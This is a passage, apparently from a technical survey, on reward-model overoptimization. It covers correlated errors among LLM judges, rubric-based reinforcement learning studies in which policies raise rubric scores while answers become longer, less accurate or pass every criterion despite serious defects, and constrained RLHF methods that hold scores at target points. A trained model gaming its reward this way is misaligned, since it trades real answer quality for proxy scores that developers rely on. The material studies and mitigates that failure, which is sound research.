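When each judge's errors are equally large, the average is most reliable when the judges disagree most. Adding judges helps little once their errors are correlated. With a correlation of 0.5, going from five judges to a hundred reduces the variance of the average only from 0.60 to about 0.51 of a single judge's variance, and adding more can't bring it below 0.5. In a test with four judges from several model families, Afrin and Shihab estimate that the panel was equivalent to about 1.5 independent judges.

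#### Searching for a high score

A given amount of error does more harm when a developer searches through more responses. Suppose a developer generates K candidates and picks the one with the highest average score. If the chosen candidate isn't the best one, its error must exceed the best candidate's error by at least the difference in quality, or it wouldn't have won. The loss in quality is therefore at most the gap between the largest and the smallest error among the K candidates. Afrin and Shihab assume that the errors have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution, and derive an upper bound on the expected loss:

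2 × √(2v × log K)

Here v bounds the spread of the error in the average score. If the errors are normally distributed, v can be the variance from the table. With five judges, 32 candidates and a correlation of 0.5 between the judges' errors, the expected loss is at most 4.1 points. This bound falls to 2.4 points if the errors are uncorrelated, and rises to 5.8 if the correlation stays at 0.5 but there are 1,000 candidates.

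This bound is loose. In simulations with normal errors, the actual loss never exceeded 12% of it. The bound also doesn't cover ordinary reinforcement learning, because training changes the distribution of responses and so may change the distribution of errors. Afrin and Shihab extend the result to searches that react to earlier scores, but only if the bound on the errors still holds after each step. That is hard to know when training pushes the policy towards the judges' mistakes.

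#### Why the scores cannot reveal a shared error

Afrin and Shihab prove that shared errors cannot be detected from the scores without outside information or further assumptions. Suppose some explanation divides the scores into quality and error. Let h be any function that assigns a number to each response and averages zero over the responses to a prompt. Adding h to the quality and subtracting it from every judge's error leaves the scores unchanged, along with every statistic computed from them.

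Suppose five judges all score answers with a summary at the end 1 point higher than otherwise identical answers without one. The summaries may make the answers 1 point better, or they may be worthless and all five judges overrate them by 1 point. Both explanations predict the same scores and the same agreement among the judges.

This result means that when every score rises, a developer can't tell from the scores alone whether quality rose or a shared error grew. The developer needs an outside measure of quality, which Afrin and Shihab call an anchor, such as a program that checks whether an answer is correct.

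Noise in the anchor looks exactly like an error that the judges share, because if the anchor wrongly gives a response a low score, all the judges appear to overrate it. In one simulation, the average score's true error variance is 0.625, so an anchor with a noise variance of 0.5 would raise the estimate to about 1.125. Two anchors with independent errors solve this problem, because only the judges' errors appear in both comparisons. But suitable pairs may be hard to find. Two language models that Afrin and Shihab tried as anchors had a rank correlation of 0.42 on mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts, where they tended to rank responses in opposite orders.

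Afrin and Shihab also compared selecting answers by their lowest score with selecting them by their average score, using five judges and 32 candidate answers to each of 120 school mathematics problems. Selecting by the lowest score gave a correct answer for 10.8% of the problems and selecting by the average for 10.0%, a difference of one problem. No method of combining the judges' scores was reliably better than averaging. This is a weak test, because only 3% of the answering model's attempts were correct. Afrin and Shihab also measured the quality of the selected answers but did not report whether all five scores rose.

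### Rubrics and the judges that apply them

Rubrics make it easier to look at the components of a reward separately. A rubric is a list of weighted criteria, such as "lists at least three symptoms", for judging responses to a prompt. A language model, often called the verifier, checks whether a response meets each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. Each criterion works like a small reward model that returns 0 or 1.

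In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (May 2026), Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at Scale AI studied in detail how this fails. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions. Some runs used a weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, which agreed with stronger judges on 83% of medical and 76% of science criteria before training. Others used a stronger verifier, GPT-OSS-120B, which agreed on 92% in both fields. A panel of three frontier models from different companies graded the same responses but was not used in training.

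Every 25 training steps, the researchers took the criteria that the verifier had newly begun to count as met and measured what share of them, by weight, all three panel members rejected. Under the weak verifier, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. Under the strong verifier, it showed no upward trend and stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science.

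A different verifier may make the same kinds of mistakes. The weak verifier wrongly gave credit about seven times as often as the strong one, but the kinds of mistakes occurred in nearly the same proportions. Both gave credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, when they inferred a statement the answer never made, or when the answer only addressed a related topic. A panel of such verifiers would probably share many errors.

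These figures show that a score can rise for bad reasons, but they don't refute the Pareto premise. The weak-verifier results are mostly totals, so scores on some criteria may have fallen. The panel's total also didn't fall below its starting point. In medicine it rose from 25% to a peak of 38% and ended at 36%, so by the panel's verdicts the final policy still met the rubrics better than the original model did.

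#### Leaving out criteria at random

A rubric that never changes may be easier for a policy to exploit. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, August 2026) removes a random share of the criteria at each training step. The method scores all responses to a prompt on the same reduced rubric, so their scores remain comparable, and evaluation always uses the full rubric.

They trained models with up to 8 billion parameters and tested them on questions from other datasets, grading each answer with both the training judge and a stronger judge. Without any omissions, the largest model's score from the stronger judge on difficult medical questions peaked at 31.2% after about 240 steps and then fell, while its score from the training judge kept rising to 72%. On science questions, the score from the stronger judge fell 21.5 points from its peak.

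Randomly removing about half of the criteria raised the stronger judge's average score late in training from 28.2% to 30.1% in medicine and from 50.4% to 57.4% in science. But the science score still fell by 16.4 points from its peak. One likely reason is that random removal doesn't change the direction of the average training signal. It adds noise, which is largest when a response's advantage depends on a single criterion. It can't add a criterion that the rubric lacks or correct a mistake that the judge makes on every criterion.

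Omitting criteria independently also does little if several of them reward the same thing. If three criteria all ask for clear organization and each has a 50% chance of removal, all three are removed only 12.5% of the time. Yang, Guo and colleagues therefore also tested removing similar criteria as a block, which further improved the stronger judge's scores.

The main comparisons again use total scores, but the totals on the training rubrics were high enough to limit how low any large component could be. In medicine, the model satisfied 98% of the rubric weight late in training. Any group of criteria with 10% of the weight must therefore have scored at least 80%, because a lower score would have put the total below 98%. So most substantial components probably rose. However, these are the training judge's scores on the training domain, and the decline in quality appeared on other datasets.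 The Pareto premise requires the rise and the fall to occur on the same prompts.

### What a rubric leaves out

Even a verifier that applies every criterion correctly can reward worse answers. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the original model with the final policy from the medical run that used the strong verifier. Judges who used the rubric preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, judges from the same panel preferred the original model on 78.4%.

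The judges also rated both models from 1 to 7 on separate qualities, again without the rubric. Completeness rose from 4.56 to 5.63. Factual correctness fell from 4.85 to 4.00, relevance from 5.91 to 4.82, and safety slightly, from 5.76 to 5.61. Conciseness fell from 5.71 to 2.80, as the answers had become nearly three times as long. The overall rating fell from 4.91 to 3.89.

For this comparison, Mahmoud and colleagues also report how often the answers met each category of criterion.

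| Category of criterion | Share of weight | Original model | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| States a specific fact | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
| Lists required items | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% |
| Style and communication | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| Includes a safety disclaimer | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| Avoids something undesirable | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |
| Is factually correct | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |
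| Mentions a topic | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% |
| Other | 1.1% | 19.7% | 24.4% |

The score fell in one category, so the full rubric shows a failure of the weighted sum, not of the Pareto premise. But that category carries only 5% of the weight, and if the rubric had lacked it, the same two policies would have been a counterexample to the premise, because the trained policy scores higher in all seven remaining categories and is worse according to the judges who did not use the rubric. The premise holds here only because the rubric happened to include some criteria about what to avoid. Rubrics usually include few of these, since it is much easier to list the facts an answer should contain than all the ways it could mislead or ramble.

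This near-counterexample has weaknesses. Each category score is an average over many criteria and prompts, so individual criteria may have fallen even in categories that rose. The judges of overall quality were language models instructed to pay special attention to false claims, and they may share errors, as Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge. The researchers also ran each training configuration only once. Still, all three judges independently rated the trained policy as more complete but worse overall.

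#### Paying for a missed decision with easy points

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (September 2026) attributes the problem to the addition itself. After a 4-billion-parameter model was trained on medical rubrics, its score on that kind of rubric rose from 26.6 to 32.1. But its score on separate physician-written criteria for whether the answer makes the right decision for the patient fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Two judges who saw no rubric preferred the model from before this training in 66% and 94% of comparisons.

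According to the paper, this happens because points earned on one criterion can make up for points lost on another. A reminder to drink water can earn as many points as a correct decision about whether the patient needs emergency care, and is much easier to produce. The researchers tested this by editing the untrained model's answers. Naming an extra item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important piece of advice lowered it by only 0.9. Paraphrasing an answer changed the reward by about 1 point.

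When the researchers grouped the same criteria and gave credit for a group only if the answer met every criterion in it, the policy recovered a third of the loss on the physicians' criteria. Shortening the answers by 42% recovered almost nothing. Suppose a reminder to drink water and an emergency decision are worth 1 point each, and the policy gets the decision right 10% of the time. If the points are simply added, always including the reminder adds 1 point. If the two form a group worth 2 points, and success on one doesn't depend on the other, the reminder adds only 0.2 points on average.

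Compensation of this kind is not evidence against the Pareto premise, because the score falls on one criterion and rises on others. But one of the edits comes closer to satisfying the premise. Recommending an unnecessary, high-risk test changed the reward by only +0.3 points, less than a paraphrase did, because no criterion forbade it. The full method, ProRubric, therefore adds a condition to each group of criteria that cancels the group's credit if, for example, the answer would delay urgent care. With this method the policy scored 36.8 on the physicians' criteria, still below the untrained model's 54.1.

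The damage also depends on the domain. In writing, both judges who saw no rubric preferred the trained policy almost every time. In science, one preferred the untrained model in 1% of comparisons and the other in 90%, so conclusions about quality there can depend heavily on the choice of judge.

#### Answers that pass every criterion

The clearest violations of the premise come from deliberately constructed answers. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) uses a language model to search for answers that meet every criterion in a rubric but contain a serious defect. The same model, acting separately as a judge, must then confirm that the defect is present and substantially lowers quality. In one of the paper's examples, an answer correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia. The answer receives full marks because the rubric checks only the name of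 the capital.

A defective answer that scores 1 on every criterion is enough to violate the Pareto premise, even in its strict form. Suppose one policy always gives that answer, while another gives an excellent answer 99% of the time and an empty one otherwise. The first policy scores 1 on every criterion and the second scores at most 0.99, so the premise implies that the developer should prefer the first.

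It is less clear how often training would lead to such answers, since a language model wrote them to defeat the rubric. Yang, Zhang and colleagues use these answers to repair the rubric. After each successful attack, the same language model revises the rubric so that the defective answer loses marks, and the process repeats for up to seven rounds. The revised rubrics picked the better of two answers in 77.1% of cases on average across nine test sets, compared with 70.1% for rubrics that a language model wrote in a single step. The process stops early if several rounds pass without an accepted revision, which may mean that the rubric has no gaps left, or only that the model could not find the remaining ones.

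## Constrained RLHF: holding each component at its proxy point

A developer who can't remove the errors that reward models share can still try to stop optimizing each score before those errors make it misleading. Stopping the whole run early is a crude way to do this, because one reward model may become misleading long before another. *The Perfect Blend*, a 2024 Meta paper on training with a mixture of judges, calls a single stopping point impractical for this reason.

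In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (2024), Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues instead give each score its own target, which they call its proxy point. They try to train a policy until each score reaches its proxy point and then hold it there. They also raise two practical objections to a sum with fixed weights. The best weights depend on how long training lasts, since a longer run leaves more time for overoptimization. And once the scores are added, the training algorithm can't identify which component caused a change in the total.

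### Two scores for a line of dialogue

The experiments use GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, and DailyDialog, a collection of transcribed human conversations. The policy reads a snippet of a conversation and produces the next utterance. Two components score this utterance, both by comparing it with what the person in the transcript said next.

One component is METEOR, a metric developed for machine translation that measures how closely two texts match in words, synonyms and phrasing. The other uses a classifier that sorts utterances by intent, such as informing, asking or directing. A response scores 1 if its intent matches that of the real reply and 0 otherwise, so a policy's average intent score is the fraction of its responses that match.

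Human ratings would have been expensive, so Moskovitz and colleagues used the average of six other text metrics in place of the true reward. Three measure overlap with the real reply, and three measure output diversity, such as how many different word sequences the output contains. They rescaled each metric to run from 0 to 1 over the range it covered in training runs on a single score.

They picked these six metrics so that the average would first rise and then fall as either score increased, and they state that the average isn't meant to model human preferences. The rise and fall in their experiments is therefore not evidence that overoptimization is common. The experiments can only test whether constraints help once it occurs.

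### Finding the proxy points

Moskovitz and colleagues first looked for each score's proxy point separately. They trained five runs on METEOR alone and five on intent alone, all without a KL penalty. They used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a policy gradient algorithm that limits the size of each update. In both sets of runs the evaluation peaked and then fell. A component's separate proxy point is its score when the evaluation peaked.

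But the turning point for one score depends on the other scores, as the padding example showed, so they also looked for a joint proxy point. They pooled the measurements from the ten runs, where each measurement consists of an intent score, a METEOR score and an evaluation. They then fitted a polynomial surface that predicts the evaluation from the two scores, and took its highest point outside regions with little data. This point is at 0.48 for intent and 0.23 for METEOR, which differs from the pair of separate proxy points.

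An invented example shows how such a difference can arise. Suppose two scores are a and b, and quality is

−(a − 1)² − (b − 1)²

so the best policy scores 1 on both. Suppose also that training on a alone raises b half as fast. Quality along that path is −(a − 1)² − (a/2 − 1)², which peaks at a = 1.2. Going slightly past a = 1 is worthwhile here, because it also brings b closer to its best value. Training on b alone peaks at b = 1.2 for the same reason. A developer who combined the two separate points would aim for 1.2 on both scores, where quality is −0.08 instead of 0. If training on one score left the other unchanged, both runs would peak at 1 and the separate points would be correct.

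The fitted surface is a weak basis for a precise target. A polynomial of degree 10 in two variables has 66 coefficients, and Moskovitz and colleagues fitted them to about 200 measurements, all from runs that maximized one score or the other. None of these runs reached the joint point. When they repeated the fit with fewer measurements per run, the peak stayed in the region where both scores are high. But their smallest sample had only 50 measurements, five per run, which is fewer than the number of coefficients, so many different surfaces would fit it equally well.

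The surface also assigns a single predicted quality to each pair of scores, although policies with the same scores can differ in quality. In one example from Moskovitz and colleagues, replies to the same prompt from three training methods all match the intent and have a METEOR score of 0.22, but their evaluations are 0.64, 0.66 and 0.69. Averaging over thousands of prompts evens out accidental differences like these, but not systematic differences between policies.

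### Multipliers as changing weights

Once a developer has chosen the targets, constrained reinforcement learning offers a way to reach them. It maximizes one objective while keeping other quantities above or below set limits. In the standard form, with J₀ for the main objective and θᵢ for the limit on score i, the problem is

maximize J₀(π) subject to Jᵢ(π) ≥ θᵢ for every i

In two of the main variants, J₀ is the negative of the KL divergence from the reference policy, so the policy should change as little as possible while still reaching every target.

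The usual method for solving such a problem combines the objective and the limits in one formula, called the Lagrangian:

J₀(π) + μ₁(J₁(π) − θ₁) + … + μₙ(Jₙ(π) − θₙ)

The numbers μᵢ are called multipliers, and none may be negative. Training adjusts the policy to increase the formula's value while adjusting the multipliers to decrease it. If score i is below its limit, the bracket after μᵢ is negative, so μᵢ rises to decrease the value. If the score is above its limit, μᵢ falls until it reaches zero.

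The limits don't depend on the policy, so at any moment the policy is training on J₀ plus a sum of the scores weighted by the multipliers. The developer chooses targets for the scores, and training adjusts the weights to reach them.

If the constraint is an equality, Jᵢ(π) = θᵢ, the multiplier can also become negative when the score overshoots its target. Training then pushes the score back down.

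#### Keeping the weights within bounds

Unbounded multipliers made training unstable, so Moskovitz and colleagues passed each one through a bounded function. They used a sigmoid, which ranges from 0 to 1, for floors and a hyperbolic tangent (tanh), which ranges from −1 to 1, for equalities. With two components, the weight on the KL objective is 2 minus the sum of the two bounded multipliers.

When both scores are far below their floors, each gets a weight near 1 and the KL objective gets a weight near 0, so the policy trains on the plain sum of the scores. When both are well above their floors, their weights approach 0, the KL weight approaches 2, and the policy moves back toward the reference policy. Under equality constraints, if both scores overshoot until their weights are −0.5, the KL weight is 3.

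Moskovitz and colleagues also used little momentum when updating the multipliers, because otherwise a weight stayed high long after its score had reached the target. They checked the constraints against the scores that responses actually received, because the second network that PPO normally trains to predict future scores was inaccurate early on and would have set the weights wrongly.

These changes don't guarantee that training settles. The known guarantees for this kind of method cover the average of all the policies during training, not the last one. Suppose the METEOR score is below its floor. Its weight keeps rising until the score reaches the floor, and by then the weight is too high for the score to stay there. The score overshoots, the weight falls, and the score drops again. A run that alternates between 0.21 and 0.25 averages 0.23, as intended, but the developer gets whichever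 policy the run ends on. Moskovitz and colleagues suggest that future work could use ReLOAD, an earlier algorithm by Moskovitz and other researchers that guarantees the last policy converges.

### Floors, caps and equalities

The same targets can serve as minimums, maximums or exact values. Moskovitz and colleagues compared these variants with ordinary training on a weighted sum.

| Method | What training aims for | Limits on the component scores |
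|---|---|---|
| PPO | Highest weighted sum, within a KL limit | None |
| PPO-SAT | Smallest weighted squared distance from the targets | None, but a penalty for missing a target in either direction |
| μ-PPO | Smallest KL divergence | A floor at each proxy point |
| All-PPO | Highest weighted sum, within a KL limit | A cap at each proxy point |
| ξ-PPO | Smallest KL divergence | An equality at each proxy point |
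| NM-PPO | Smallest KL divergence | An equality at targets that change during the run |

Floors can prevent overoptimization in μ-PPO because the main objective pulls the policy back toward the reference policy, and only the floors push the scores up. Raising a score beyond its floor usually increases KL divergence and brings no benefit. But floors don't prevent overoptimization when raising one score also lifts another past its floor. If reaching a METEOR score of 0.23 brings the intent score to 0.50, the weight on intent falls to zero, but nothing pushes intent back down to its floor of 0.48. ξ-PPO can push it down by making the weight negative.

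All-PPO comes closest to capping each score. It still maximizes the weighted sum, but the multipliers push down any score that exceeds its cap.

PPO-SAT has no multipliers, so the developer still has to choose fixed weights. Another flaw is that its formula applies the squared penalty to each response's score instead of the policy's average. A single intent score is always 0 or 1, so with a target of 0.48, the formula, taken literally, gives a response with the right intent a slightly larger penalty (0.27) than one with the wrong intent (0.23), although a policy could meet the target only by getting the intent right 48% of the time.

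### Results

μ-PPO and ξ-PPO reached higher evaluation scores than PPO, PPO-SAT and All-PPO, and ξ-PPO finished slightly ahead of μ-PPO. Each result averages five runs of 128,000 training steps. To keep the comparison fair, Moskovitz and colleagues tried ten settings of the weights for PPO and ten for PPO-SAT, and used the best. Finding the proxy points had also taken ten runs.

The constraints mostly worked as intended. ξ-PPO kept both scores close to their targets, All-PPO kept them below its caps, and μ-PPO roughly reached or exceeded its floors. The intent score under μ-PPO kept rising past its proxy point, which may be why that method ended slightly behind ξ-PPO.

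All-PPO did worse than the other two constrained methods, probably because its training was less stable. Its objective pushes up the same scores that its constraints push down, and its weights and scores oscillated more in example runs. This is a problem with the optimization. It doesn't show that limiting scores from above is a mistake, since ξ-PPO also limits them and did better.

Moskovitz and colleagues think μ-PPO and ξ-PPO did well because they adapt the weights and the policy together. They point out that even the ideal multipliers might not produce the same policy if used as fixed weights from the start. But the experiment doesn't isolate this explanation, because both methods differ from PPO in other ways. They also use the proxy points, and they keep pulling the policy back toward the reference policy instead of only limiting how far it moves. Using the proxy points was not enough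 by itself, since PPO-SAT also used them and did less well.

#### Moving the targets

They then trained ξ-PPO with both targets 10% lower or 10% higher than the joint proxy point.

| Targets | Intent | METEOR | Effect on the evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% lower | 0.432 | 0.207 | Rose faster at first, then levelled off lower |
| Joint proxy point | 0.480 | 0.230 | Best result |
| 10% higher | 0.528 | 0.253 | Worse |

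With low targets, the policy reached them early and then moved closer to the reference policy for the rest of training. When the targets were high, the KL objective had essentially no effect. This can happen because the weights are bounded. If both scores stay below their targets, both of their weights approach 1, the KL weight approaches 0, and ξ-PPO becomes ordinary training on the sum of the two scores, with no KL penalty.

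Targets at the joint proxy point also worked better than targets at the two separate proxy points, as the example with a and b would suggest. Both comparisons use the same evaluation that determined the joint point, so they confirm that the fitted surface predicted the outcome of new runs reasonably well, but they don't test the targets against any other measure of quality.

#### Longer training

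Weights chosen for a training run of one length may not suit a longer run. Moskovitz and colleagues kept the settings they had chosen for the original length and trained PPO and ξ-PPO for three times as long, with three runs of each. ξ-PPO was more stable, but one of its runs failed after about twice the original length, when its METEOR score fell below the target and its evaluation score also dropped. Three runs are too few to reliably estimate how often such failures would occur.

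### Whether both scores ever passed the joint point

The most interesting test of the Pareto premise compares a policy at the joint proxy point with one that scores higher on both components. If the higher-scoring policy is worse, the premise is false for these two scores and this measure of quality.

The fitted surface can't settle this, because its data come from runs that each maximized one score, and none of them reached the joint point. Any prediction about policies that score higher than that point on both is an extrapolation from the fitted polynomial.

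The constrained runs come closer to a counterexample to the premise. μ-PPO passed its intent target but only roughly reached its METEOR target, so its slightly lower evaluation is not a clear case. The run with targets 10% too high is a better candidate because it aimed above the joint point on both scores and ended with a lower evaluation. Moskovitz and colleagues write that this run optimized the scores beyond the point where they are useful. If its average scores ended above 0.48 and 0.23 at the same time, it is a counterexample.

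But they plot only the evaluation for that run, not its two scores, and a run can miss its targets. For instance, it might have ended at 0.51 for intent and 0.22 for METEOR, in which case the premise would not apply. So the experiment shows that aiming too high on both scores lowered the evaluation, but it doesn't show that both scores actually rose.

### Searching for the targets during training

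Ten preliminary runs is a lot of computation to find two targets, and more components would require even more. NM-PPO therefore searches for the targets within a single run, using the Nelder-Mead method, a search procedure that needs only a function's value at each point it tries.

With two scores, the search starts from three pairs of targets, which form a triangle. ξ-PPO trains the policy toward each pair and evaluates it there. The search then replaces the worst pair with its mirror image on the opposite side of the triangle. If the new pair is very good, the search moves further in that direction. If it is bad, the search tries a point closer in or shrinks the triangle. It repeats these steps until the triangle settles on a peak in the evaluation.

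The choice of starting triangle was crucial. Some combinations, such as a very high METEOR score with a very low intent score, are practically impossible to reach, and a search that started from them wasted most of its run. Moskovitz and colleagues therefore started close to the reference policy's scores and limited each pair of targets to at most an eighth of the run.

NM-PPO achieved strong results in 256,000 steps, whereas ten preliminary runs and a final run of ξ-PPO together take about 1.4 million. In some runs NM-PPO found the highest point of the fitted surface, and in others it stopped at a lower peak. It could miss good policies on the way to its next targets because it measures quality only when it reaches them. Moskovitz and colleagues caution that the range of reachable targets was small, so the starting triangle had a fair chance of already containing a decent pair of targets.

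NM-PPO again beat PPO when BLEU, another measure of overlap with the real reply, was added as a third component, and it used about a third of the total training steps. But BLEU is also one of the six metrics in the evaluation as the paper defines it, with a weight of one sixth. The policies were therefore trained partly on a metric used to evaluate them, so the result is weak evidence that the method works with more components.

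### How far these results carry

The evaluation measures quality only roughly. In one sample conversation, a patient describes a sore throat and a headache, and the doctor offers an examination. ξ-PPO's reply asks whether the patient has a fever and gets an evaluation score of 0.70. PPO-SAT's reply asks for the patient's name, then repeats the word "Moth", and still gets 0.60. A human rater would presumably see a much larger gap. Moskovitz and colleagues also note that high intent and METEOR scores in their samples do not necessarily come with high evaluation scores.

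Neither component is a reward model in the usual sense. METEOR is a formula, and the intent classifier was trained on labelled categories instead of comparisons between responses. Both scores are computed using what a real person said next, which a developer training an assistant on new questions doesn't have. They may also fail differently from learned reward models, whose errors tend to grow on responses unlike those in their training data.

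All the methods also require some access to the true objective, as Moskovitz and colleagues acknowledge. They suggest pausing training periodically to ask human evaluators, or using feedback from another AI system. If each of the 200 or so measurements behind the surface required 500 human ratings, finding the joint point would take 100,000 ratings. A developer could instead use these ratings to improve the reward models. Ratings of responses from late in training would be especially useful, because reward models are least reliable there. If five measurements per run are enough, the total falls to 25,000 ratings.

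### A new test with a learned reward model

Dai and others later tested the method under more realistic conditions in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025), though only with a single reward model. They replaced human judges with a gold model, as Gao and colleagues had. The gold model had 8 billion parameters and labelled 30,000 pairs of responses for training proxy models with 774 million, 1.1 billion and 2.7 billion parameters. The policy was Alpaca-7B, an instruction-following model.

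To find the proxy point, Dai and colleagues ran PPO several times without a KL penalty, noted where the gold score started to fall, and chose the most cautious value. They used this value as a constraint in a method they call Constrained PPO. In one place they describe the constraint as keeping the score below the proxy point, but the optimization problem they write down minimizes KL divergence while keeping the score at or above it, as μ-PPO does.

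Constrained PPO kept the proxy score near its target, but the gold score continued to change. Dai and colleagues conclude that the proxy score alone may not be enough to tell when overoptimization starts. They also observed the instability typical of methods with multipliers.

This result is a serious problem for any method that relies on a target score, because a proxy point holds only for the optimization path on which a developer found it. Here that path came from PPO without a penalty, whereas Constrained PPO also minimizes KL divergence. Even within one run, the policy can move between responses that get equal scores from the proxy model but different scores from the gold model.

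Another of their measurements suggests why the gold score can change in this way. They sorted the responses from training by whether every token (a word or piece of a word) was one that the proxy model's training data made plausible at that point. They then paired each response with one from the initial policy and checked whether the proxy and gold models scored the same one higher. The two models agreed in 75.9% of cases when all the tokens were plausible but in only 58.1% when some were not, where guessing would give 50%. The share of responses with implausible tokens grew as training went on, so a run could hold its average proxy score constant while that score became a less reliable guide to the gold score.

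Their own method, Behavior-Supported Policy Optimization (BSPO), gives the lowest possible value to any token that is implausible under the proxy model's training data and leaves the values of other tokens unchanged. It sets no cap or floor on the score. With all three proxy models, the proxy score and the gold score both rose throughout training, and BSPO reached a higher gold score than Constrained PPO, a KL penalty or ensembles of four reward models.

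BSPO only addresses reward model errors on unfamiliar responses. Dai and colleagues assume a well-trained reward model, and note that one that misjudges preferences in its own training data could still mislead the policy. For example, if human raters tend to prefer long answers, long answers are common among the preferred responses in the data, and BSPO does not discourage them. Dai and colleagues leave an extension to several reward models for future work.

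### Limits on violations instead of scores

*Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen et al., 2026) adapts multipliers to a newer training algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO). GRPO samples several responses to each prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, and divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly training encourages or discourages the response.

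The method has one main reward and any number of rules. For each rule, the developer sets the highest acceptable rate of violations, such as 1%. This can stop a policy from breaking rules to gain reward. But the main reward has no cap, so if the reward model becomes misleading at high scores, the policy keeps maximizing it within the rules.

The weights also work differently from those in ξ-PPO. With zₖ for the adjustable number behind rule k and z₀ for the one behind the main reward, the weight on rule k is

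exp(zₖ) / (exp(z₀) + exp(z₁) + … + exp(zₙ))

and the main reward gets the remaining weight. All the weights are positive and add up to 1. A rule that the policy keeps breaking can take over nearly all of the training signal, but the weight on the reward can't turn negative.

#### Add first or standardize first

Girgis and colleagues found that the result depends on when GRPO divides by the standard deviation. Under the obvious approach, which adds the weighted reward and penalties and then standardizes the total, a component's influence depends on how much it varies as well as on its weight.

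Suppose the reward has a standard deviation of 1 and the policy breaks a rule 1% of the time, which gives the penalty a standard deviation of about 0.1. If the two are uncorrelated and each has a weight of 0.5, the reward has ten times as much influence on the total as the penalty. Even if training raises the penalty's weight to 0.8 and lowers the reward's to 0.2, the reward still has two and a half times as much influence. Changing one weight also changes the standard deviation of the total, and with it the influence of every other component, so the multipliers no longer have the effect the developer expects.

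Girgis and colleagues instead standardize each component separately before adding them together, so that a component's influence matches its weight. They tested this in a simple grid world, where an agent had to reach a goal while keeping lava contact and low battery to at most 1% of the time each. Standardizing first made training more stable. They report that their method also kept to its limits better in a driving benchmark and on mathematical reasoning, while performing the task equally well or better.

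They note that standardizing each component separately no longer preserves the original objective exactly. The standard deviations differ from prompt to prompt, so the effective weights do too. As in the earlier example of medical questions and jokes, such weights can rank two policies in the opposite order from their average scores. A change may therefore count as an improvement on every prompt during training even though every average score falls.

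## What a cap implies for the Pareto premise and the weighted sum

A developer who trains toward a target score may have to reject policies that score higher. This contradicts the Pareto premise only if the target is a cap rather than a floor.

### Floors and caps

Suppose a developer accepts a policy only if its expected score on each reward model reaches a floor. If one policy passes, any policy that scores higher on every reward model also passes, so a floor never counts a higher score against a policy. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) uses floors and calls this satisficing, or settling for what is good enough. Its method maximizes one objective and requires the others only to reach acceptable thresholds. The paper leaves open whether this reduces overoptimization. It may not, since the main objective has no upper limit.

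A floor violates a different premise of the argument for the weighted sum, the independence axiom. Suppose a developer wants a harmlessness score of at least 1 and, among policies that reach it, prefers the most helpful. Policy A scores 1 on harmlessness and 0 on helpfulness, while policy B scores 0 and 2, so A ranks higher because only A reaches the floor. Mixing each half and half with a policy that scores 2 and 1 gives a mixture with A that scores 1.5 and 0.5, and a mixture with B that scores 1 and 1.5. Both mixtures reach the floor, so the more helpful mixture with B ranks higher. The independence axiom rules out this reversal, but the ranking still satisfies the Pareto premise.

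Caps conflict with the Pareto premise. In the padding example, with a cap of 1 on both reward models, a policy that always gives the good response passes with scores of 1 and 1. A policy that always gives the padded response fails with scores of 2 and 1.5, although under the premise the developer should prefer it. An equality constraint has the same effect, because it also excludes every score above the target.

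A floor combined with a KL objective, as in μ-PPO, can also favor a policy over others with higher scores, but only because the others are further from the reference policy.

### Satiation and distrust

A developer may cap a score because of satiation, meaning that more of the quality would add no value. For example, someone who asks for three restaurant suggestions may gain nothing from a sixth. A developer may also cap a score out of distrust, because the score has stopped measuring the quality.

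Under satiation, a higher-scoring policy is neither better nor worse. This contradicts the Pareto premise, which requires the developer to prefer the higher-scoring policy, but it is compatible with the weak form, which allows ties. Satiation is also a poor reason to exclude the higher-scoring policy, because the developer only needs to stop rewarding further gains, which a floor does.

Distrust is a more serious challenge if the developer thinks that higher scores now go with worse answers, because then even the weak form fails. A developer who thinks the score has merely become uninformative expects no difference on average, and so has no more reason to exclude the policy than under satiation. Moskovitz and colleagues clearly have distrust in mind, since they want to keep the policy from exceeding each reward model's "threshold of usefulness". A developer who distrusts the scores can still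 accept that a policy is better if all its qualities improve, and only has to deny that the scores still track those qualities.

In the padding example, suppose the developer caps each individual response's scores at 1. The padded response then scores 1 and 1, the same as the good one, so training favors neither. Under exponential reweighting from starting probabilities of 0.60, 0.39 and 0.01, the good and padded responses keep their ratio of 39 to 1, and the true reward approaches 0.95 as the KL penalty weakens. A developer who distrusts scores above 1 could instead subtract twice the excess over 1 from each score. The padded response then scores 0 and 0.5, and the true reward approaches 1 in the same limit. With either method, the developer can still add up the altered scores.

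A capped reward can still keep agents from learning a task. In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) trained agents to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal in a small grid world. The agents also received a reward for relieving three simulated needs, capped at 0.75 per episode. When Metoyer added an action that reset the needs, the agents learned the task in 2 of 80 runs, compared with 71 of 80 without it. Yet on every layout that Metoyer checked, the policy with the highest total reward still completed the task; the learning algorithm rarely produced a policy that did. The agents were far simpler than language models, but the result is a warning against treating a bounded reward as safe.

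### From target scores to weights

Holding average scores at set targets leads to the same policy as maximizing a weighted sum, if the developer chooses the policy closest to the reference policy among those that meet the targets.

Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020), in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, study this problem for text with prescribed average features. For instance, every text should be about sports and half of the texts should mention a female character. They look for the distribution that meets these requirements with the smallest KL divergence from the original language model. For reward models with target scores θ₁ to θₙ, the solution has the form

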